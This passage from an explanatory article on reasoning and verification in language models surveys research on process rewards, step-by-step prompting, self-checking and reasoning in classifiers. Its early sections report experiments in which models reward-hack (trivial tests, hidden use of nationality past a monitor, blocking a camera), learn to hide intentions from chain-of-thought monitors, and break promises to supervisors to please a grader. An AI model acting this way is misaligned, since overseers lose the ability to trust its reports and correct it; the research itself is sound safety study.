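where rₜ is its immediate reward and aₜ is an overseer's approval, a judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. A model can still learn long plans, but only through actions whose value the overseer can foresee.

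Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments.

- *Programming*: A Gemini model writes tests for a program, then writes the program. It earns rewards for correct tests and for code that passes them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.
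- *Loan decisions*: A Gemini model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly. After ordinary training, the decisions depended on nationality even though a monitor penalised any mention of it and found almost none. With MONA they did not, and accuracy was close to the best possible without that information.
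- *Boxes and a camera*: A simple program earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and the task ends when a camera sees this happen. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended.

Both methods used the same rewards for each action, but only the one with the shorter horizon stopped the cheating, so step rewards alone were not enough. This is a problem for the original safety argument, because the usual way of training on step rewards still favors early actions that make later rewards easier to get.

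The source of the approval also matters. In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results a frozen model got when it completed the task. The decisions began to depend on nationality again, because the approval now rewarded whatever led to a good result. Rollout labels have the same weakness, so they would not suit MONA. In these experiments, approval came from language models or a computed function, though human overseers could give it in practice.

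The loss in performance from using MONA is hard to state as one number. MONA should earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, although in the programming test the lower reward went with better code. MONA would also make it harder for a model to learn good strategies that overseers cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which at first looked like a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

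MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single action, such as telling users what they want to hear. The model still has an incentive to make each action look good to the overseer, whether or not it is good.

### Reasoning written for the grader

The main objection to rewarding visible reasoning is that a model can learn to write whatever its grader approves of. The grader sees only the text, so reasoning that conceals a bad plan can score as well as reasoning with no such plan. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that OpenAI researchers found current models can learn to hide their intentions when training puts enough pressure on their reasoning. In that case, process supervision would make the reasoning look safer while removing a useful warning sign.

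Training may also teach a model to put its grader's preferences above those of its users or developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

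Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar change in a second test, which involved falsifying reports. They also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more strongly, though the increase was small or uncertain on some. Results changed much less for conflicts that did not involve the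 grader, such as those between users and company leaders.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards are the main cause, because following the grader works well in almost any training task. But they studied one training run and did not compare outcome rewards with step rewards. A PRM is also a grader, so rewarding steps might have the same effect.

### Leaving the reasoning unrewarded

One reply is to reward only results or actions, not the chain of thought, so that the chain stays informative. OpenAI aims to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning and monitors them for misbehaviour instead. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. This can work even when the reasoning isn't perfectly faithful, because a chain that omits some influences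 on an answer can still reveal a plan to cheat.

Højmark and colleagues provide some support for this approach. The late version of o3 often wrote openly about choosing the grader's preference before it broke its promise. But in separate tests, o3 versions reasoned about their grader in 30% to 32% of attempts and acted to please it in 39% to 42%. Someone who read only the reasoning would therefore probably miss some cases where the model acted to please its grader.

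Developers who don't reward the reasoning also give up the improvements that Kim and colleagues obtained. Their models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, wrote less coherent analyses when only the answer was rewarded. Developers may have to accept less coherent reasoning to get reasoning that is more revealing.

The rule is also easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded some models' chains of thought during training, but its analyses found no clear loss in how well people could monitor them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A small amount of accidental grading may do little harm, but that does not show that it would be safe to train a model on step rewards throughout. OpenAI warns that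 its models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today but may not stay that way.

Developers can use step grading without putting this pressure on the chain of thought. A PRM used only to choose among finished solutions does not train the model to write solutions that fool it. An overseer using MONA could approve a model's actions without scoring the reasoning behind them.

Developers can also grade the explanation a model gives its user without rewarding the chain of thought that precedes it. That would suit proofs, but it would not make the explanation a full account of how the model reached its answer. In Young's experiment, a rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final responses. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the hint appeared in 93% of chains and in none of the responses.

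## Prompting a model to reason in steps and check its own work

Users who cannot train a model can still ask it to write out its steps or to review an answer it has given. Any improvement then has to come from what the model can already do.

### Where asking for steps helps

The early successes of step-by-step prompting were mostly in arithmetic, and later work suggests that they do not extend much further. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues gathered 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct prompting from 110 conference papers. Asking for steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. Even this small gain overstates the advantage of step-by-step prompting, because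 it uses more computation.

The team then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. It held even on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, where up to 95% of the gain from reasoning in steps came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

To find out why steps help with mathematics and logic, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from calculation. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. Then either the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan in steps, or a computer ran the plan. Having a plan accounted for little of the improvement; most came from working through it, which the computer usually did better than the model.

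Asking a model to reason in steps can also lower its scores when a question depends mainly on looking at an image. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions about images. Asking for steps improved scores by 6.1% in mathematics and 2.9% in science, but lowered scores by 4.6% for locating objects and 4.8% for counting them. A separate analysis in the paper found that reasoning models re-examined the image less and less as the chain of reasoning went on.

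### Models that write out steps anyway

Sprague and colleagues compared prompts that ask for steps with prompts that ask for the answer alone. Many newer models write out steps when given neither instruction, so asking for steps makes less difference. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured the difference on GSM8K with three fairly small models from 2024.

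| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral, 7 billion | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

Llama, the model with the least training in mathematics, gained 14 points from the sentence, and the other two gained about 2. In one example, Llama began with a wrong answer, reached the right one partway through its explanation, and then returned to the wrong one. Asking for steps makes this less likely because the model writes its working before its answer.

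Worked examples lowered the scores of the two stronger models. Pushkin and colleagues think that having to imitate an unfamiliar style of solution interfered with solving the problem. The examples also made scoring less reliable. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for answers in the dataset's own format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its answer as a number.

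For reasoning models, the effect of the prompt is too small to distinguish from random variation. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. With the model's built-in reasoning turned on, adding "Solve this step by step" made no difference at the lowest temperature, reduced the number of problems solved by two or three at the middle settings, and increased it by three at the highest. The researchers conclude that users should choose the prompt and the temperature together. But they took only one response per problem at each setting, so a difference of three problems could easily be chance. Over all four temperatures, the model succeeded in 85 of 156 attempts with the instruction and 87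 without it. Turning on the built-in reasoning had a far larger effect, raising the success rate from 7% to 55%.

A 2025 Wharton School report on the decreasing value of chain-of-thought prompting reached a similar conclusion. As Salah and Muneer summarize it, asking reasoning models for steps brings minimal benefit, and simple, direct prompts may be preferable. Developers now offer a setting for reasoning effort instead. According to *Exstill* (2026), the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 let users choose low, high or maximum effort, and both default to maximum.

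### Checking a draft with separate questions

Asking a model to check a finished answer is a different request from asking it to reason before answering. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues describe a procedure for catching false statements of fact. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
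3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

A prompt for the second step could be "List questions that would check each fact in this draft." In one example, the user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates a question about where each was born, answers Chicago and Boston, and removes both names.

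The third step works best if the model cannot see the draft. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so it is more likely to repeat a false claim that is already in the prompt. In a test with Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, 17% of the names in the drafts were right. This rose to 29% in the final lists when the model wrote and answered the questions in one pass with the draft in view, and to 36% when it answered them in a new prompt without the draft.

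The wording of the questions also affects accuracy. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were correct when the model used open questions such as "Where was she born?", compared with 19% for yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question has to repeat the claim, and the researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with it whether or not it was true.

The method works because models often answer individual questions about facts more accurately than they state those facts in a draft. About 17% of the names in the original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. By contrast, adding "Let's think step by step" to a request to Llama 2 produced longer lists with a smaller share of correct names.

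Checking also removes some correct answers. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of about a third. The results for short biographies were better. With an extra step that compared the answer to each check with the draft, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The biographies therefore averaged roughly nine correct facts both before and after checking, but about half as many false ones after.

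### Checking each step against its premises

Separation also helps with checking a chain of reasoning. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) first asked ChatGPT whether whole chains were correct. It approved nearly all of them, including 93% of the faulty ones. The researchers suspected that too much irrelevant material surrounded each step.

Their remedy is to have the model number the facts in the problem and state which earlier lines each step uses. For the pen problem, the relevant lines might be:

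- #2: The shop sells 24 pens singly.
- #5 (by #1): The shop buys 5 × 12 = 60 pens.
- #6 (by #2 and #5): It has 60 − 24 = 32 pens left.

The model checks line 6 in a new prompt that contains only lines 2, 5 and 6, followed by an instruction such as "Does the last line follow from the others? Explain, then answer yes or no." The prompt leaves out the boxes, the bundles and the final answer. A chain of reasoning passes only if every step in it passes.

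The table shows how ChatGPT did on equal numbers of sound and faulty examples from six sets of problems, where guessing would score 50%.

| What the model saw | Sound reasoning approved | Faulty reasoning caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and all the premises | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and only the premises it cites | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| The same, without a sample check in the prompt | 75% | 31% | 53% |

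Hiding irrelevant premises improved the average by 12 points, and including a sample check improved it by 16. The method did best on GSM8K, at 84%. It failed on a task of joining the last letters of several words, probably because each step depends on all the earlier ones.

These checks require many calls to the model. By default, Ling and colleagues generated ten chains per problem and checked each step three times, so a four-step problem would need 120 checks. Removing chains that failed the checks slightly lowered final-answer accuracy compared with a plain majority vote, partly because some of those chains had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The method is therefore better suited to users who need sound reasoning than to those who need only the answer.

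Premise-by-premise checking can also miss a misreading of the problem. Asked how many pennies a girl had, ChatGPT converted her ten quarters into 250 pennies and added them to the total. The check did not detect the mistake because the arithmetic was correct. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a newer version in which a program recalculates the numerical steps. This removes arithmetic errors but not misreadings.

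### Working backwards from the answer

A third procedure ignores the steps and tests the answer. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022), Weng, Zhu and colleagues have a model produce several candidate answers. For each one, the model adds the answer to the problem as a fact, hides one of the original numbers and tries to recover it. For the pen problem, the prompt might be:

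"A shop buys X boxes of 12 pens. It sells 24 pens singly, ties the rest into bundles of 4 and sells each bundle for 3 dollars. The bundles bring in 27 dollars. What is X?"

With 27 dollars, there must have been 9 bundles, 36 pens in bundles and 60 pens in all, so X is 5, which matches the original problem. With the wrong answer of 24 dollars, the total is 56 pens, and X would be 4⅔ boxes. The program hides each number in turn and repeats the test, because the model can make mistakes here as well. The score of a candidate answer y is

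Score(y) = Σ (number of hidden values recovered correctly), summed over all repetitions

and the candidate with the highest score wins. Some numbers cannot be recovered from any answer. If the question is how much someone earned at the weekend, the answer carries no information about the hours worked on Friday.

With an OpenAI model of the time, the backward check raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% for a single chain to 65.1%. But majority voting alone reached 78.0%, and adding the check raised that only to 78.3%. The check also can't find trace errors, because it tests only the final answer. The lucky solution to the pen problem would pass, since its answer of 27 is correct.

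In the original method, the model also has to rewrite the question and answer as a statement, which can introduce new mistakes. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) uses a fixed template instead.

### When a review makes answers worse

Most people who want a model to check its work simply ask it to look again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by having models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. One of their review prompts was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

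| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | CommonsenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

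Reviewing corrected some wrong answers, but it made a larger number of right answers wrong. GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonsenseQA probably has to do with how plausible the wrong options often sound. Asking the model to find problems with its first choice may push it towards one of these options.

The prompt's wording explains part of the drop in accuracy. With the more neutral request "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation," GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question out of 200. But none of the wordings raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

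A strong model has little to gain from a review and a lot to lose. If a is the accuracy before the review, f the share of wrong answers it fixes and h the share of right answers it spoils, accuracy rises only when

(1 − a) × f > a × h

To raise GPT-4's accuracy above its starting 95.5%, the review would have to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. For Llama 2, which starts at 62%, the threshold is about 1.6 times.

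Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, which Huang and colleagues traced to flaws in the comparisons. Some experiments used the answer key to stop the review once the model was right, so accuracy could never fall. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. In another study, the model had to write text using a list of concepts, but only the review prompt made clear that it had to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and a review then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

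In one test, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated by reading and criticizing one another's answers. After nine responses, the debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

Chain-of-Verification is consistent with these results because it was tested on factual tasks, and its verification questions are easier than the original task. A general review of a solution to a mathematics problem is about as hard as solving the problem, and the model does the review with its first attempt still in the context.

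### Reasoning models and their own mistakes

The models that Huang and colleagues tested had not been trained to reconsider their work in the middle of a chain, as DeepSeek-R1 and its successors have. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, examined how far this ability goes. They used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and wrote four kinds of unhelpful text:

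- rambling with no content
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- an attempt at the right question that contains mistakes and ends in a wrong answer

When the researchers asked the models whether a passage was helpful, most recognized the first three kinds. They were poor at recognizing the mistaken attempts, and much worse at this than at solving the same problems from scratch.

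The researchers then placed the same passages at the start of the model's own chain of thought and let it continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of passage, by up to 92% of its original level. Large models could identify an unrelated passage almost perfectly when asked about it, but they often continued it when it appeared in their own chain of thought. With short unrelated passages, the smallest model recovered better than the largest.

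Yang and colleagues read 30 of the failures caused by short unrelated passages. In 29 of them, the model stopped to reconsider but only rechecked details of the wrong problem. An instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for mistaken attempts and for full-length passages about an altered question. Accuracy still reached at most about half of what the models achieved without the passage.

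Inserted passages differ from mistakes a model makes by itself, which it may correct more often. The team also could not run the test on closed models such as OpenAI's o1, because users cannot access their chains. Still, the results suggest that starting a new conversation is safer than asking a model to reconsider a long chain that has gone wrong.

### Which checks add information

A check is most useful when it can fail for different reasons than the draft did. Running a program is such a check, because the output does not depend on the model's assessment of the code. Huang and colleagues point to earlier work in which models repaired their code much more successfully when given the results of running it, and corrected other answers using search engines and calculators.

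Looking up documents helps most with facts that the model never learned. In the biography test, Perplexity AI, which looks up documents, scored lower overall than Chain-of-Verification but did better on very rare facts, where a model without documents can only repeat its own guess.

A second model is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. A model trained to check steps may catch errors that the first model misses, but a copy of the first model is prone to miss the same errors. Majority voting has the same weakness, because all the samples come from one model.

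In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank the kinds of evidence that can confirm AI systems' scientific work. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical experiments. A model's own opinion is in the lowest group. They cite ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work.

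## Step-by-step prompting in text classification

Text classification gives each text a label from a fixed list. A company might sort the messages sent to its chatbot into "safe" and "unsafe", and a psychologist might mark which pieces of writing express gratitude. Such tasks rarely involve the multi-step calculation behind most of the gains from step-by-step prompting that Sprague and colleagues measured. They also often require a confidence score, which the company, for example, would use to decide which messages to block.

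### What changes when the reasoning comes first

With direct prompting, a model reads a text x and gives each label y a probability, p(y | x). With step-by-step prompting, it first samples a chain of thought z and then gives the label a probability that depends on both, p(y | x, z). The chance that this procedure produces label y is an average over every chain the model might have written:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over all chains z

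A single run uses only one chain of reasoning. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains about a message give a final probability of 0.98 that it is unsafe, and the other 40% give 0.03. The average is 0.60, which correctly marks the message as borderline, but any single run gives either 0.98 or 0.03, and both look like clear verdicts. Majority voting over many chains would reveal the disagreement, but it would take many times the compute.

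By the time the model gives its label, it has already written an argument for a particular label. The probability it assigns then partly reflects how well the label fits that argument, so the probability can be high even if the argument is wrong.

### Seven strategies on five datasets

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, measured how much reasoning helps with ordinary classification. They tested four small and five large models without giving them any labeled examples, and compared seven strategies:

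- direct prompting
- a single chain, prompted with "Let's think step by step"
- majority voting over several chains
- a long chain of up to 2,048 tokens, for models that support it
- *tree of thoughts*, which explores and scores several branches of reasoning
- *graph of thoughts*, which can also merge branches
- *bagging of cues*, which collects separate observations about the text and combines the labels they suggest

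They scored the results by macro-F1. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of texts given the label that should have it, and *recall*, the share of texts that should have the label and were given it. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

The table shows the average change from direct prompting for the five large models, in points of macro-F1.

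| Dataset | Labels | Single chain | Majority voting | Long chain | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Four news topics | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.4 | −6.6 |
| TREC-QC | Six types of question | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative review | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −4.4 |
| SemEval-2018 | Ironic tweet or not | −0.4 | +0.2 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| iSarcasmEval | Sarcastic tweet or not | +1.3 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +2.6 |

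Guo and colleagues say that large models typically gain 1% to 3% from a single chain or majority voting. The average gain across all 25 combinations of model and dataset is lower, at 0.5 points for a single chain and 1.0 for voting. Gains differ widely between models, as the next table shows.

| Model | Dataset | Direct | Single chain | Long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AG News | 87.86 | 86.69 | 87.71 |
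| Gemini-2.5-Flash | SemEval-2018 | 79.33 | 74.77 | 77.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | iSarcasmEval | 53.68 | 60.59 | 63.95 |
| Kimi-K2 | iSarcasmEval | 56.41 | 57.15 | 68.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | iSarcasmEval | 31.97 | 52.99 | 60.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | iSarcasmEval | 62.14 | 52.21 | – |

The more elaborate strategies often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as direct prompting, but the extra tokens did not reliably improve the labels. For GPT-5.2, majority voting used 13 times as many tokens and raised the average score over the five datasets from 87.3 to 87.7. Tree of thoughts used 17 times as many and reached 88.0. The long chain scored highest, at just under 89, with fewer than four times as many. On Qwen3-8B, tree of thoughts used 30 times as many tokens as direct prompting and scored 69.4, while majority voting scored 78.0 with about a quarter of tree of thoughts' tokens.

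### Topics and irony

The topic of a news story is usually plain from its words, so reasoning adds little and can draw attention to side issues. In an example from Guo and colleagues, direct prompting correctly filed a story about wireless broadband in the Indian state of Kerala under science and technology, but tree of thoughts filed it under world news. Reasoning can also lead to a defensible label that differs from the dataset's. For the question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?", a single chain of reasoning changed the model's answer from "human", the expected type, to "description".

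Irony depends on a gap between the literal meaning and what the writer means, and a chain of thought can spell out that gap. For the tweet "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers," the model's direct answer was "non-ironic", and a single chain of thought corrected it.

Some of the largest gains may come partly from weakening a model's bias towards one label. Qwen3-8B's direct answers on iSarcasmEval were right only 32% of the time, worse than a coin toss, which suggests a strong bias of this kind. A single reasoning chain raised its accuracy to 59%. Llama-3.1-8B, which may have been less biased, fell from 77.5% to 56% with a single chain.

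Labeled examples can also improve a weak baseline. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's direct score on AG News rose from 78.3 to 86.0, higher than the 83.9 it reached with reasoning and no examples. On the SemEval-2018 irony task, it scored 44.0 with neither, 60.7 with examples, 66.1 with reasoning and 78.2 with both. On TREC-QC, however, examples lowered its direct score by 3.5 points.

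The design of the benchmark probably affects these comparisons. Guo and colleagues used a fairly high temperature, 0.9, for every strategy. A chain of several hundred tokens has many more chances to go wrong than a one-word label, and majority voting gets credit for correcting some of those errors. They ran each combination five times, but for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, many of the strategies that use more compute show no variation between runs. That would be surprising at this temperature, so those scores may come from fewer runs.

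### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Accuracy and F1 describe a classifier at one setting, usually the one where it picks the more probable label. A company that screens millions of harmless messages may need a much stricter setting to limit the *false positive rate*, the share of safe messages that the classifier wrongly flags. It wants the highest recall it can get on unsafe messages while keeping that rate at about 1%.

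Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested reasoning under this constraint at Apple. They studied two tasks: detecting unsafe messages or responses, and detecting *hallucinations*, here meaning answers that the supplied documents do not support. They tested three kinds of model:

- general models, such as Qwen2.5, which reasoned only when prompted
- reasoning models, such as QwQ-32B, whose reasoning the team could switch off
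- models that had received extra training for one of the two tasks

To get a score, the team had the model begin its verdict and read the probabilities of the two possible labels. For safety, the score is

s = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))

In the reasoning condition, they let the model finish its reasoning before they read the score s. They raised the threshold for s until no more than 1% of the safe messages exceeded it, then counted the unsafe messages above it.

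| Model | Task | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Recall at 1%, with reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained for safety | Safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Lynx-8B, trained for hallucinations | Hallucinations | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucinations | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
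| K2-Think | Hallucinations | 85.7% | 83.1% | 53.3% | 54.4% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in every row but lowered recall at the strict limit on false positives, though only by about one point for K2-Think. The loss in recall shrinks as the limit loosens. For QwQ-32B on hallucinations, recall was equal with and without reasoning at a false positive rate of 3%, and higher with reasoning at 5%.

For the safety-trained Llama model, reasoning raised accuracy but made the overall ranking of messages slightly worse. The chance that a random unsafe message scored higher than a random safe one was 0.88 without reasoning and 0.86 with it. Direct prompting was less accurate probably because the standard threshold of 0.5 suited its scores badly, which simply changing the threshold could fix. On hallucinations, however, reasoning improved the overall ranking for Lynx-8B from 0.84 to 0.88.

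### What this means for 10,000 messages

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on this proportion. The table applies the results for the safety-trained Llama model to this example.

| False positive rate | Safe messages flagged | Unsafe messages caught, with reasoning | Unsafe messages caught, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
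| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 1% | 99 | 14 | 40 |
| 3% | 297 | 32 | 55 |
| 5% | 495 | 46 | 63 |

At 99 false alarms, the model catches about 14 unsafe messages when it reasons and about 40 when it doesn't. This means that about one in eight flagged messages is unsafe with reasoning, compared with about two in seven without.

With reasoning and the standard threshold of 0.5, the same model would catch 77 of the 100 unsafe messages but also flag about 1,515 safe ones. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a classifier that approved every message would be 99% accurate without catching any unsafe ones.

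### Why reasoning makes errors harder to filter out

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to what they call polarization. After reasoning, the safety-trained model gave mostly scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, even in many of the cases it got wrong. Without reasoning, more of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to be in that range.

To see how this happens, the team cut chains off after each token and recorded the score, which is the probability that the message is unsafe. For one safe message, the score rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all the safe messages that a model went on to flag, it climbed throughout the chain and ended close to 100%. Some of that climb is inevitable because the average includes only messages that ended with a high score, so the near-certainty at the end is more informative than the climb.

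A safe message that the model wrongly reasons is unsafe can score as high as a truly unsafe one. A threshold strict enough to exclude nearly all such mistakes therefore also excludes many correct detections. When mistakes have middling scores, a threshold can remove them and keep the clearest detections. Extreme scores are not harmful in themselves, since a threshold could still separate the messages perfectly if every unsafe one scored 0.9999 and every safe one 0.999.

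Extra training widened the gap between classifying with and without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues trained the Llama model on about 128,000 safety examples that included written reasoning. This lowered its recall at a 1% false positive rate by 15.7 percentage points when it wrote out its reasoning and raised it by 8.2 points when it did not.

Results at such strict settings are fragile, because the threshold depends on the few safe messages with the highest scores. In a small dataset, a few wrong labels could change the threshold considerably. But the pattern appears in the averages for every model tested, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The study did not include the largest commercial models, which may make fewer confident mistakes.

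### When reasoning helps at the strict setting

The clearest exception is CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 with supporting passages. At a false positive rate of 1%, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without it. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the sound answers even at the standard threshold, so a stricter threshold had few confident mistakes to exclude.

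The exception depends on the model as well as the data. K2-Think also did much better on CovidQA with reasoning, at 79.6% against 44.0% without it. The two Lynx models, which were trained for this task, did better without reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 57.4% with reasoning and 68.8% without, and the 70-billion-parameter version caught 85.0% with and 93.8% without. Reasoning seems to help at a strict setting when it removes nearly all the false alarms the model would otherwise make, and a well-trained direct classifier may already make few.

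### Two partial remedies

The more successful remedy was to score each text both with and without step-by-step reasoning and average the two scores. Suppose a safe message and an unsafe one both score 0.99 with reasoning, but 0.2 and 0.8 without it. Their averages are about 0.6 and 0.9, so a threshold can separate them. The direct score adds little computation because the model produces only one label.

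For QwQ-32B on CovidQA, averaging the modes with and without reasoning raised recall to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues say the average consistently matched or beat the better mode on hallucinations. Results on safety were more mixed. For Qwen2.5-32B, recall at 1% was 24.1% with reasoning, 36.1% without and 33.0% with the average. The average had the highest accuracy, so a user who needs one classifier for several settings might still prefer it.

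The other remedy was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least, say, 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. It improved recall much less with direct prompting, which still had higher recall overall.

Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 was a poor substitute for reading its label probabilities. On safety classification, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without when using the stated numbers, compared with 16.8% and 30.6% when using label probabilities with the same prompts. On several datasets, the stated numbers caught nothing. Models tend to repeat a few values, and if more than 1% of the safe messages share the highest value, any threshold that flags a message will exceed the 1% limit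 on false positives.

This is a practical problem because some companies do not reveal label probabilities. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, chose GPT-4.1 models for part of their study because these were OpenAI's last series to give developers token probabilities. Users of other models can sample several chains and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as a score, but ten chains allow only eleven different scores and cost ten times as much as one.

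### Screening biomedical articles

Proboszcz and Cichosz tested four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on a task that many medical researchers do by hand. To review the evidence on a group of drugs, experts read hundreds or thousands of abstracts and decide which articles to examine more closely. They used expert decisions from 15 such reviews, in which the experts selected between 2.2% and 34.5% of the abstracts.

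Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds and runs from 0 to 1. They also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the final labels with the true ones and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Area under the curve | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, using label probabilities | 0.363 | 0.171 |
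| Direct, with three similar labeled examples | 0.476 | 0.163 |
| Reasoning and label in one response | 0.252 | 0.188 |
| List of relevant phrases, then label | 0.241 | 0.181 |
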